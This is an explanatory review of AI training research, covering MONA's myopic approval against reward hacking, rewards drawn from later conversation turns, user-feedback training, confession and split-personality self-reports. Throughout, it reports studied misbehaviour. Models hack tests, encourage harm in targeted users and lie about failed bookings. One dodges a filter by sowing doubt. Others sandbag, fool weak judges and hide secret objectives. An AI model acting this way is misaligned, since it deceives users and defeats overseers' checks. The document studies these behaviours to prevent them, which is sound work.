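When MONA training started from a network that always hacked, the network unlearned the hack in about the time it took to learn the task from scratch. MONA can therefore remove a learned hack as well as steer a model away from discovering it. But the approval in these runs came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, so the agent could have done equally well by copying that policy. Real uses of MONA would need approval from overseers who can't do the task that well themselves.

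### When approval depends on outcomes

In another two-step task, about loan decisions, the model learned a hack under ordinary reinforcement learning. MONA prevented the hack, but it returned when the approval was the score a frozen model got by finishing the task.

Outcome-based approval fails because it adds a path to the diagram from the action, through later states, to approvalᵢ, which is used to score that action. If a frozen model finishes the task, the trained model can't coordinate with its own later steps, but it can still learn to steer the frozen model.

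Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. The table applies the main ones to test-writing:

| Basis for approving the tests | What trivial tests would probably earn |
|---|---|
| Whether the overseer could use them to write a correct program | Little |
| The overseer's prediction of how useful they will be | Little, if the overseer notices that they are trivial |
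| A prediction market, where people bet on the final pass rate | A lot, if traders foresee the trivial program |
| The pass rate when another model writes the program | A lot |
| The pass rate when the model in training writes it | As much as under ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the overseer's prediction, but an overseer can observe some results without undoing the method. In the discussion of a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also titled *MONA*, Rohin Shah recommended showing the overseer the immediate effect of each action when an agent operates a computer. If the agent clicks the wrong link, the overseer can then see which page opened, without waiting to learn whether the whole task succeeded.

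### Hacks within a step and strategies that MONA gives up

MONA doesn't prevent a hack that fits into a single step. In the test-writing experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected output. Any program that passes the tests earns the same reward before the length penalty, so MONA doesn't deter this. The penalty discouraged such programs because they are long, but it probably encouraged the other hack, in which the model wrote trivial tests so that a very short program would pass.

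The protection also depends on where one step ends and the next begins. If a developer treated the tests and the program as one step, the step's reward would be the sum of their rewards, and trivial tests would again score higher, 1.115 to 0.595. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. Shorter steps are easier to judge, but they make the agent depend more on the overseer's foresight.

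That dependence can exclude good strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move in its second game against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have struggled to learn this move, because people could not have predicted its value. In his interview with Lindner, Filan was less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a panel of strong players might have approved it. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to measure how much better than the amateur it could become.

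In theory, MONA could surpass its overseers, because they only have to recognize good actions, not think of them first. Suppose the approval equals the future reward that an expert could expect after each action. An agent that maximizes the immediate reward plus this approval will do at least as well as the expert, and better if the expert sometimes overlooks the best action. An agent that copied the expert perfectly would only match the expert's performance. The proof assumes that both the approval and the optimization are perfect.

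Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought those systems could do only limited harm, and that developers could usually notice reward hacking and correct the reward. They advised more monitoring first, and proposed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

### The debate about myopic training

Richard Ngo had questioned the approach in a 2020 post, *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. Filan summarized one of Ngo's arguments using the example of a model that writes a book. After the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue and approves if the result seems good. If the overseer imagines a book that sells well but doesn't foresee that it will be propaganda, the approval rewards the first step towards writing propaganda. The model then learns a long-term strategy from what the overseer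 imagines.

Lindner accepted that such a strategy could score highest under the overseer's approval, but thought training was unlikely to find it. The early steps would have to look better than ordinary good work before the strategy produced any benefit, and he expected the first steps of most hacks to look strange or useless. Filan replied with a case in which each small step towards a bad result could look slightly better than the last. They agreed that approval is most dangerous when the overseer correctly foresees a high score but not the bad way the agent will achieve it. The overseer would have no reason to approve the setup if they foresaw neither, and would reject it if they foresaw both.

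A small example from the paper shows why Farquhar and colleagues could not prove a stronger result. Lindner described it in the interview as a choice between two paths, with these approximate rewards:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum after two steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | 9 | −91 |

An agent that counts only the first reward takes the upper path and gets the best total, while one that counts two rewards takes the lower path and gets the worst. A short horizon can therefore lead to the best long-term result by accident, and it could lead to the first step of a hack in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be rare and much less dangerous than training that directly rewards the whole hack, but that is a judgment about real tasks that the theorem doesn't establish.

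The model may also have learned aims elsewhere, and could then choose a step because it helps those aims later, even though MONA doesn't reward it for doing so. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah list this as a limitation of the method and trace the concern largely to discussions such as Ngo's.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike described a different problem in a 2020 paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They found that even learners meant to be myopic can influence their own future inputs if an outer process selects or adjusts them according to their performance over time. The same could happen with MONA if a developer trained ten models and kept the one whose programs passed the most tests that it had written itself, since this would favor models that write easy tests. Keeping only successful runs for supervised training would have a similar effect.

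### A small test of learned approval

Heath's extension replaces the perfect approval in the camera task with approval from two trained classifiers. One estimates the probability that a move comes from a run with the intended behavior, and the other estimates the probability that it comes from a run with the hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behavior only 11.9 per cent of the time.

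This is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails at moving boxes has little chance to carry out a hack that requires moving several. Longer training might improve its behavior or lead it to the hack. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking, so someone had to recognize the hack beforehand, but MONA is meant for cases in which nobody can recognize the hack beforehand.

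## Rewarding replies for how the user responds later

In the MONA experiments, an early step could make a program's tests easier or block a camera. In chat, an early reply affects the user, who may later rate the conversation. If that rating counts towards the early reply's score, training can teach the model to ask questions whose answers will help it later. It can also teach the model to mislead the user, because a misled user may give a better rating. Researchers have produced both results with simulated users.

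### A score from simulated futures

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply by continuing the conversation after it, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user for up to two more turns. This is done three times, and the scores of the resulting conversations are averaged. The simulated user has a goal that the model can't see, such as a particular article or a working program. It is instructed to make little effort, keep its early requests vague and make occasional mistakes. A clarifying question can therefore bring out new information, which was not possible with REFUEL's simulated user.

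The score of each conversation is

success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity

The success term compares the last solution in the conversation with a reference solution. The middle term penalizes text that the user has to read or write, and the interactivity term is another model's rating between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user asks for a program but leaves out a requirement. The model can write a program of 400 tokens at once, which is right 30 per cent of the time, or ask a question of 60 tokens. After two more turns, the program is right 40 per cent of the time if the model answered at once and 70 per cent if it asked. The conversations have then reached 1,400 and 900 tokens. The judge rates the immediate answer 0.3 for interactivity and the question 0.6. With λ at 0.0005, the value Wu and colleagues used for programming, these invented figures give:

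| What the score counts | Answering at once | Asking first |
|---|---|---|
| Success of this reply | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Success, length and interactivity of this reply | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| The same three, after two more turns | 0.00 | 0.85 |

A question contains no program, so it gets no credit for success until the simulation reaches the program that follows. But the question already scores highest in the middle row, because the judge gives higher scores to interactive replies. CollabLLM therefore rewards questions both for the success of later programs and for being interactive, and only the first depends on later turns.

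An example from the paper has the same pattern. A user wants a function that splits a text file into tokens. The untrained model writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model first asks which tokenizer to use and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the untrained model's reply. The trained model's question scored slightly higher on the combined score for the reply alone, and much higher on the score from simulated futures.

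To make training data, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write several candidate replies at each turn, and scored each reply by simulating how the conversation would continue after it. They added the best-scored reply and the simulated user's response to the history before the next turn, so every turn supplied a training target. They used 500 such conversations per task for supervised training or preference tuning of Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained some versions further on replies the model wrote itself.

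### What CollabLLM gained

The tests covered writing documents, programming and mathematics, again with a simulated user. One baseline was the original model, and another was the same model prompted to ask questions and be proactive.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Overlap with target article (BLEU) | Programs passed (per cent) | Mathematics solved (per cent) | Interactivity, average of three tasks |
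|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 37.3 |
| Prompted to be proactive | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 47.2 |
| Supervised on the best-scored replies | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 56.0 |
| Preference tuning, including its own replies | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 68.0 |

Wu and colleagues report an 18.5 per cent improvement in task performance over the better baseline. The absolute gains on the three tasks are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. Four points on 200 mathematics problems is only eight problems, which could be luck, although performance improved on all three tasks. Interactivity rose much more, but the reward included a rating for interactivity, so the increase partly reflects what training directly rewarded. Some of the gain may also come from imitating GPT-4o, which wrote the data for the supervised version.

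A comparison on the document task isolates the effect of later turns better. Wu and colleagues trained some versions whose scores covered only the current reply, including one with all three terms of the formula, and others whose scores also covered the next one, two or three turns. Covering more turns generally improved the documents and shortened the conversations. They chose two turns as a compromise between these gains and the computation needed for simulation.

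They also tested whether the model trained on programming had learned when to ask, using questions from another dataset that people had labeled as ambiguous or clear. The original model asked for clarification on 16 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 10 per cent of the clear ones. After training, the figures were 53 and 28 per cent. The model had become somewhat better at telling the two apart, but the main change was that it asked about three times as often for both kinds.

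In one study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and writing took 10.4 per cent less time. Writing with CollabLLM also took 15.6 per cent less time than with the proactive prompt, which led the model to ask unnecessary questions. Of the participants who used CollabLLM, 57 per cent rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39 per cent for the original model. If the participants were split evenly among the assistants, this 18-point difference is about two standard errors.

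One participant complained that the original model had agreed with almost everything, and another said CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given. The study is good evidence that people liked working with a model that asks questions, but weaker evidence about the quality of the documents, because participants rated their own.

### When satisfaction is the whole score

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on simulated user satisfaction, without a reference solution. Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, now an old and small model. Another language model rated each reply from the user's point of view on a scale from 1 to 10, and each conversation's score was the average of its ratings.

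In each round, the software collected 160 conversations and kept the ten with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest. Training made every reply in the high-scoring group more likely and every reply in the low-scoring group less likely. In a conversation with two replies, the first was therefore also rewarded or penalized for the rating of the second.

| Setting | Replies per conversation | What the model learned |
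|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a temptation, such as gambling or theft | 1 | To encourage it |
| A user asks about politics | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| A booking tool fails, which the user can't see | 2 | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user considers doing something risky for the first time | 2 | To leave out the dangers |

Before training, the model had shown almost none of this behavior except in the last setting. It learned the behavior within a few rounds. The same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

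In these experiments, every user rewarded the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made most users in the first setting prefer good advice. Even when only 2 per cent rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while still giving the others good advice. It identified them from notes on their character, such as a tendency to follow the chatbot's advice without question.

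Selecting extreme conversations may help explain this. Such users make up two per cent of all users, so about three of 160 conversations would involve one. All three could end up among the ten conversations in the high-scoring group, making up 30 per cent of those the model learns to copy.

The model learned the harmful behavior even when the two groups differed only in whether they liked red or blue, and it learned faster than when the notes described users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that a note about gullibility may make the model more careful at first.

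### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to the training. This had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total, but it improved scores on tests for flattery and toxic language. A developer who relied on those tests might have thought the safety data had worked. Without the safety data, training on user ratings often didn't change these scores. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded harm, the trained model's scores showed no difference from the original model's.

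They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, and none was clearly best. Filtering often reduced the harm, but the model could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that remained.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about the failed booking. The model instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather, so that the user would give up on booking. GPT-4o-mini missed this subtler strategy, even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions described hiding such an error as deception.

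### Which harms need a later reward

Flattery and encouragement of harmful behavior both appeared in conversations with a single reply, and Williams and colleagues demonstrated the selection of vulnerable users in a single-reply setting too, so none of these behaviors can depend on credit from later turns. A lie about a booking can also earn a good rating immediately.

In the risky-action setting, by contrast, the simulated users enjoyed the risky action and then rated the rest of the conversation higher. Suppose balanced and one-sided advice both earn a 6 at first, but 30 per cent of users take the risk after balanced advice and 80 per cent after one-sided advice. Users who take it rate the next reply 9, and the others rate it 6, so the second rating averages 6.9 after balanced advice and 8.4 after one-sided advice. Crediting that second rating to the first reply favors one-sided advice,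 while using only the first rating would favor neither. In the MONA paper's terms, the model has a control incentive over what the user does.

Williams and colleagues did not train this setting with only the first reply scored, so their results don't isolate the effect of how far into the conversation reward is counted. They tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and they found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They took this as a sign that their training method was too weak for long conversations, and the result doesn't show that longer conversations are safe.

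In another experiment, the users' opening messages gave few clues about which kind of user was writing, and the model struggled to distinguish the groups in one turn but not in two. When the opening messages were identical, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with users who would reward this and in 20 per cent of the others. The model could learn to do this even if training scored each reply separately, because it reads the user's second message before writing its second reply. Giving the first reply credit for later turns would add an incentive to use that reply to test the user.

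Newer work confirms that scoring single replies is enough to cause serious harm. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings, including the one about risky actions. They trained 11 models with GRPO, scoring several replies to the same message by predicted user satisfaction. Half of the users rewarded harmful replies, and the researchers measured how much more harmful the replies to these users were than those to the others.

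Larger models had a smaller gap in the therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84) but a larger one in the risky-action (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings. The model's role partly explains the difference, since size no longer correlated with more harm when the researchers told models in the risky-action setting that they were therapists. Removing differences in writing style between the two groups of users also brought the results close to those in the therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at detecting that a user wants approval.

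Safe behavior before training did not reliably predict how a model behaved afterward. Three Qwen models all started with a gap of zero, but after training the one with 4 billion parameters had a larger gap than the two smallest models. The largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, and all the users were simulated, so the trend with size may not hold for current chatbots.

Eshuijs and colleagues also found that asking the user a question raised the predicted rating in both advice settings. A model trained on single-reply ratings can therefore also learn to ask questions, if the raters like being asked. Rewarding a question for the information it brings out requires later turns.

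### Learning from what real users write next

Simulated users are a substitute for something that chat companies already have in large amounts. After a bad reply, a real user often writes what was wrong with it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn this next message into a score for each token of the preceding reply:

score = log p(token, given the history and the user's next message) − log p(token, given the history)

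In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.5 originally and 0.05 when the model is also given the complaint. The comma's score is the log of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, which is log 0.1, or −2.3. If "YES" goes from 0.7 to 0.9, it scores +0.25. Training makes the comma less likely and "YES" more likely, without a separate reward model.

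The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, which gave about 50,000 replies with a follow-up. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies, so the histories were borrowed. These are the scores before and after training:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Following explicit instructions | Hard mathematics and coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
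| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, supervised | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, preference-tuned | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the changes are small, and Qwen3-4B's decline is an exception to the claim that the method leaves other abilities intact. Still, the improvements are useful because they came from unedited chat logs that no one had to label.

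The formula would probably discourage clarifying questions. In the spreadsheet conversation, the model asks for the program's name and the error message, and the user supplies them. A model that has already read this answer has no reason to ask, so the question's tokens would probably get negative scores. Training on those scores would push the model to guess, as the teacher that knew the complete task did in the earlier experiment on changing requirements. Kleine Buening and colleagues measured general answer quality, which would not reveal this effect.

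*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also uses follow-up messages, but has the model rewrite the reply that the user was unhappy with. Its rewriting instructions require the new version to stay safe and ethical even if the user suggests otherwise. This guards against openly harmful requests, but would help less when a user merely wants to hear that a bad plan is good.

Real feedback is also noisy, although most negative feedback follows an unsatisfying answer, according to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). Training on the feedback improved results on MTBench but not on a harder benchmark. A stronger model did not necessarily produce better answers by revising the original using the feedback than by answering from scratch, which suggests that some of the benefit of such methods comes from the stronger model.

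*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) deliberately applies loss to the user's words by training a model to predict how the user will respond to its draft reply. The model can revise the draft before sending it. Training compares the prediction with the user's response. For discarded drafts, a simulated user supplies the response afterwards, since a real user could not. This training could help a model foresee a misunderstanding, but it would also help the model work out which wording will please someone.

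### Clicks, continued chats and other behavior

Companies can also score replies by what users do. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how developers optimized a social chatbot for engagement over 15 versions. In reinforcement learning, they used fixed conversation histories and trained the chatbot only on the last reply. They also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They used these predictions to select examples for supervised training, but say that how to use them effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question.

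A new version of a model can score higher on a learned reward without engaging users more. The reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, while another trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. In a test with real users, one measure of engagement hardly changed and another fell by 2.9 per cent. The developers then treated win rates above 65 per cent as a warning.

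That check can detect a chatbot that users engage with less, but not one that keeps them engaged in a harmful way. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to promote well-being, cites a report of a user whose sleep and eating deteriorated over days of conversation while the chatbot kept encouraging him. A score based on whether the user continues the conversation would count each of those replies as a success and penalize a reply that ended the conversation by solving the user's problem.

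*Learning through Discernment* (2026), on small models that learn from their users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes where possible. Users' later behavior is useful because, unlike thanks, it isn't done to be polite. Someone may thank a shopping assistant and then buy nothing, or return the purchase a week later. Behavioral signals can be late and biased, though, and the paper leaves open whether learning from them works over long periods.

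### The case for and against counting later turns

Later turns contain information that an immediate rating can't include. A user learns whether a formula works only after trying it, and may not learn that a booking doesn't exist until they reach the airport. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, lying about the booking raised the score because the score covered only what happened before the trip. A score that included the trip would have penalized the lie. *Position* makes a similar argument about flattery, which it attributes partly to ratings that reward agreement and validation in the moment.

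However, the person who gives the later rating has already read the earlier replies, so the rating is not an independent check on them. A longer conversation also gives the model more opportunities to learn what this person responds to, or to discourage them from checking its work. In the counseling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, extra turns did not correct a faulty reward model. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long conversations improves, although their own attempts did not show this.

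The risk therefore depends largely on whether the model can raise the later score by changing the user's mind. In CollabLLM, the user's goal is fixed before the conversation starts, and the success term compares the result with a reference. Persuading the user to accept a worse program would not improve that term, though it might save tokens by ending the conversation sooner. In the setting about risky actions, a reply that changed what the user did also changed the rating. Counting later turns is safer when the score comes from a check such as a program's tests or the airline's records. For companionship or advice about personal problems, there is often no such check, and a developer may have only the user's reactions to go by.

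## Training a final self-report apart from the answer it describes

Even when a user can't check a reply, the model that wrote it may have useful information about it, such as that it couldn't meet a requirement or that its program only appears to work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report such things. After the model has answered, a system message prompts it to write a confession, a report that lists every explicit or implied instruction, states whether the answer complied with each, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

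In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model gets the counts wrong but writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which can fool a judge that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model admits that the sentences don't have the required lengths.

### Which reward trains which message

The answer earns a reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score applies only to the confession's tokens. The confession does not affect the answer's reward. The model therefore trains on both messages, but each has its own score, as in MONA. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the arrangement to a tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep what they gained.

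Suppose the model has cheated on a programming task and its program earned 1 point. A confession earns another point if the judge accepts it, which happens 90 per cent of the time for an honest admission and 50 per cent for a false denial. If training uses only the confession's score, the model does better by admitting the cheat. But if training adds the two scores and an admission cancels the program's point, admitting earns 0.9 on average and denying earns 1.5.

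Suppose the confession's score also counts toward the answer's score. On another task, a real attempt passes 60 per cent of the time and a crude cheat passes 40 per cent of the time. The judge accepts only half of the confessions about the real attempt, because its flaws are subtle, but accepts 95 per cent of those about the cheat, because it is easy to describe.

| Message and what counts for it | Options compared | Expected reward | Training favors |
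|---|---|---|---|
| Confession: honesty only | Admit or deny | 0.90 or 0.50 | Admitting |
| Confession: honesty plus the answer's reward, which an admission cancels | Admit or deny | 0.90 or 1.50 | Denying |
| Answer: task only | Real attempt or crude cheat | 0.60 or 0.40 | Real attempt |
| Answer: task plus the confession's score | Real attempt or crude cheat | 1.10 or 1.35 | Crude cheat |

As a compromise, a developer might score confessions only for honesty but still take away the answer's reward when the model admits cheating. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task passes 10 per cent of the time, while an obvious cheat and an obscure one both pass half the time. If the model admits 90 per cent of obvious cheats and 30 per cent of obscure ones, the average reward is 0.10 for the honest attempt, 0.05 for the obvious cheat and 0.35 for the obscure one. Training would discourage the obvious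 cheat but teach the model to cheat in ways that its confessions tend to leave out.

### How often the model confessed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, using relatively little data and computation. The tests differed from the training tasks and were meant to bring out scheming, cheating, instruction violations and made-up facts. On average across these tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases.

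By that definition, the figure is a share of all answers, so the share of faults that the confessions missed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It is 8.8 per cent if half of the answers broke an instruction, and 44 per cent if a tenth did.

Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because most confessions were already correct. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report that its behavior had broken an instruction and less likely to report that it was unsure.

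Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The prompt included a warning that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50 per cent. Most of the failed confessions included the fact that the model gave wrong answers, but not that it did so to stay below the limit.

In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge for both rewards, on tasks like the letter with alternating sentence lengths. The model learned to fool the judge, which rated its answers as more accurate while a stronger evaluator rated them as less accurate. But the model's confessions became more honest, and it eventually admitted nearly every failure.

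OpenAI also trained a control model the same way but without confessions. OpenAI's published summary gives no scores for the two models on the main tasks, so it doesn't show whether confession training made the answers better or worse.

### Learning to admit a wrong answer

Supervised training can also teach a model to report on itself. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues. In each, the model gives a right or wrong answer to a school-level question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The loss covered both the answer and the honest reply, so the model also learned to give wrong answers.

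The researchers tested the model on much longer tasks in which the system prompt gave it an objective to keep secret. For example, an agent booking travel had to choose American Airlines even when other flights were much cheaper. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a secret objective.

The F1 score for detecting secret objectives was 0 for the original GPT-4.1 and 0.98 for the fine-tuned model. A score of 1 would mean that the questioning revealed every secret objective and raised no false alarms. With further questions, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

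Li and colleagues then masked the first reply, so that the model learned to admit wrong answers without learning to write them. Detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model stopped revealing details on all four. Adding an instruction to answer falsely, which made the wrong answers more like what the model would write itself, partly restored the effect. Learning to admit mistakes it hadn't written apparently taught the model much less about admitting its own. Confession training with reinforcement learning avoids this problem, because the model reports on answers it has just written.

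Training on the first replies had drawbacks, though. On new questions of the same kind, the model gave wrong answers 39 per cent of the time, although its reports on its answers were 96 per cent accurate. When the system prompt conflicted with a user's request, the model followed the system prompt 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent. Li and colleagues traced this drop to the training on wrong answers.

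That side effect complicates the main result, because the instruction to keep the objective secret was in the system prompt too. A model that follows system prompts less strictly will reveal more secrets without being more honest. Li and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the improvement, but recommend tests in which an honest answer doesn't require disobeying an instruction.

### A reporter with its own weights

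Both methods train the same weights that produce the answers. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) instead train only the weights of an added LoRA adapter, which software can switch on and off. The adapter stays off while the model answers. The software then switches it on and inserts a prompt for an honest review, which the model writes and ends with "pass" or "fail". The software removes this review before the conversation continues. Training the adapter can't affect the answers, because the original weights alone produce them.

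The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. One flaw was a higher score for answers that mention countries' populations in parentheses. Half of the answers under review exploited a flaw.

| Reviewer | Exploits detected (per cent) | Clean answers passed (per cent) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exploiting model, without the adapter | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
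| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1 | 98.3 | 72.2 |
| The exploiting model, adapter active on the whole transcript | 96.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| The exploiting model, adapter active on the review only | 78.0 | 91.5 | 84.8 |

The paper's abstract contrasts an accuracy of 96 per cent with a baseline near 0, but the two figures come from different measures. Average accuracy rose from 50 to 96 per cent, and detection alone rose from 0 to 96.6 per cent.

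Ordinary Llama had never learned about the flaws but still detected almost half of the exploits, so many of them must have been detectable without that knowledge. It also had no training as a reviewer, which could explain part of its remaining disadvantage. The text of the reviews is better evidence of inside knowledge, because it often named the invented flaws correctly even though those flaws weren't in the adapter's training data.

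The last two rows of the table differ in how the model processes the finished answer during the review. In the better version, the adapter also processes the answer, so it can learn which information to extract. In the other version, the review has to rely on what the original weights computed while generating the answer. Each version was trained only once, but the 11-point gap is large.

When the researchers first presented the method, a reader asked whether the separate voice was necessary, or whether the same training data would work just as well with the request written as an ordinary follow-up question from the user. Dietz and colleagues trained one adapter on a request written as the model's own thoughts and another on a request written as a user's demand. The two did almost equally well, so writing the request in a separate honest voice seems to add little. But both versions used the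 switchable adapter and a special marker before the review, so the comparison doesn't cover an ordinary chat reply from a permanently changed model.

### How training the last message changes the answers

Without a switchable adapter, all replies come from the same weights, so training one message can change the others even when their rewards are separate. In the retry experiments, for instance, training only the second attempt also improved the first.

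Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, measured this effect in mathematics. They rewarded three Qwen2.5 models only for judging whether their own answers were right. The model received a question and one of its answers as context, and only its judgment was a target. For comparison, they trained the same models in the usual way, with a reward for right answers. These are averages over six mathematics tests:

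| Model size | Answers right after training on answers (per cent) | Answers right after training on judgments (per cent) | Tokens per answer after training on answers | Tokens per answer after training on judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Training on judgments improved the models' answers about as much as training on answers did, and the answers were shorter. Training on answers improved judgment less reliably. On a test of judging another model's solutions, training on answers changed accuracy by 0.4, −4.6 and 4.4 points for the three model sizes, while training on judgments raised accuracy by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points.

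A likely reason is that the model received the answer without the reasoning behind it, so it often had to solve the problem again before it could judge the answer, which is good practice for answering. Confessing whether a letter has the right sentence lengths requires less of the skill needed to write the letter, so training on that confession may affect answers less.

Two other projects found that training models on comments about answers improved the answers they gave. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that learning to write critiques of flawed solutions beat imitating correct solutions by 4 to 10 per cent on mathematics tests. GPT-4o wrote the example critiques, so the model being trained may also have learned mathematics from them. In *Post-Completion Learning for Language Models*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to evaluate their answers after giving them. Adding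 a supervised loss on the evaluation, with the answer masked, raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 67.0 to 67.9 per cent.

Fei and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but they added the rewards for a right answer and an accurate self-evaluation, and used the sum to train both parts. Suppose the model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem and always predicts that its answer is wrong. It always earns 1 point, either for a right answer or for an accurate prediction. It would earn the same by deliberately giving a wrong answer, so this reward gives it no incentive to try to solve the problem.

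*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) avoids this by giving the answer and the judgment separate losses, with an adjustable weight on the judgment.

These measurements are of problem-solving skill, and honesty in the final report seems to carry over to the answers less easily. The model in *Spilling the Beans* completed its secret objectives about as often as before, and in OpenAI's experiment with the weak judge, the answers got worse while the confessions became more honest. Barak and colleagues therefore describe confessions as a way to report misbehavior, not to prevent it.

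### Faults that the model or the judge can't recognize

Even an honest report will omit faults that the model hasn't detected. OpenAI attributes almost all the faults that confessions missed to ambiguous instructions or to the model's failure to detect its mistake. The reviewers in split personality training were also very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless their training covered such cases. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false.

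Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that training a model to report faults it doesn't detect can backfire. They chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer. Training it to report according to the facts eliminated most of its later tendency to reveal secret objectives, but much of that tendency returned when they trained it to report according to its own mistaken beliefs instead.

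A model may also be able to report what it did but not why. In a discussion of the sandbagging result, one of the developers agreed that confessions currently reveal actions better than reasons. To find the reason, researchers usually have to change the prompt, for instance by removing the warning about deployment, and check whether the behavior changes.

The other main objection is that a model could learn to fool the confession's judge, just as it fools the answer's judge. Barak and colleagues reply that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a real attempt at a hard programming task has a 10 per cent chance of passing and a cheat has a 50 per cent chance, so cheating earns more reward. Even if a false confession also succeeds half the time, an honest one earns more reward as long as the judge accepts it more often than that. The model can make that likely by pointing to the lines of code that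 cheat.

The experiment with the weak judge supports this argument, but the conditions were favorable, because anyone can check a sentence's length once the confession points to it. A critic of the method described a harder case, where the model has subtly tampered with a measurement. The model could confess to a few small faults and leave out the tampering. Suppose the judge would notice the omission 0.1 per cent of the time, but would misunderstand a full confession and reject it 5 per cent of the time. Leaving out the tampering then earns 0.999 points on average, and a full confession earns 0.95.

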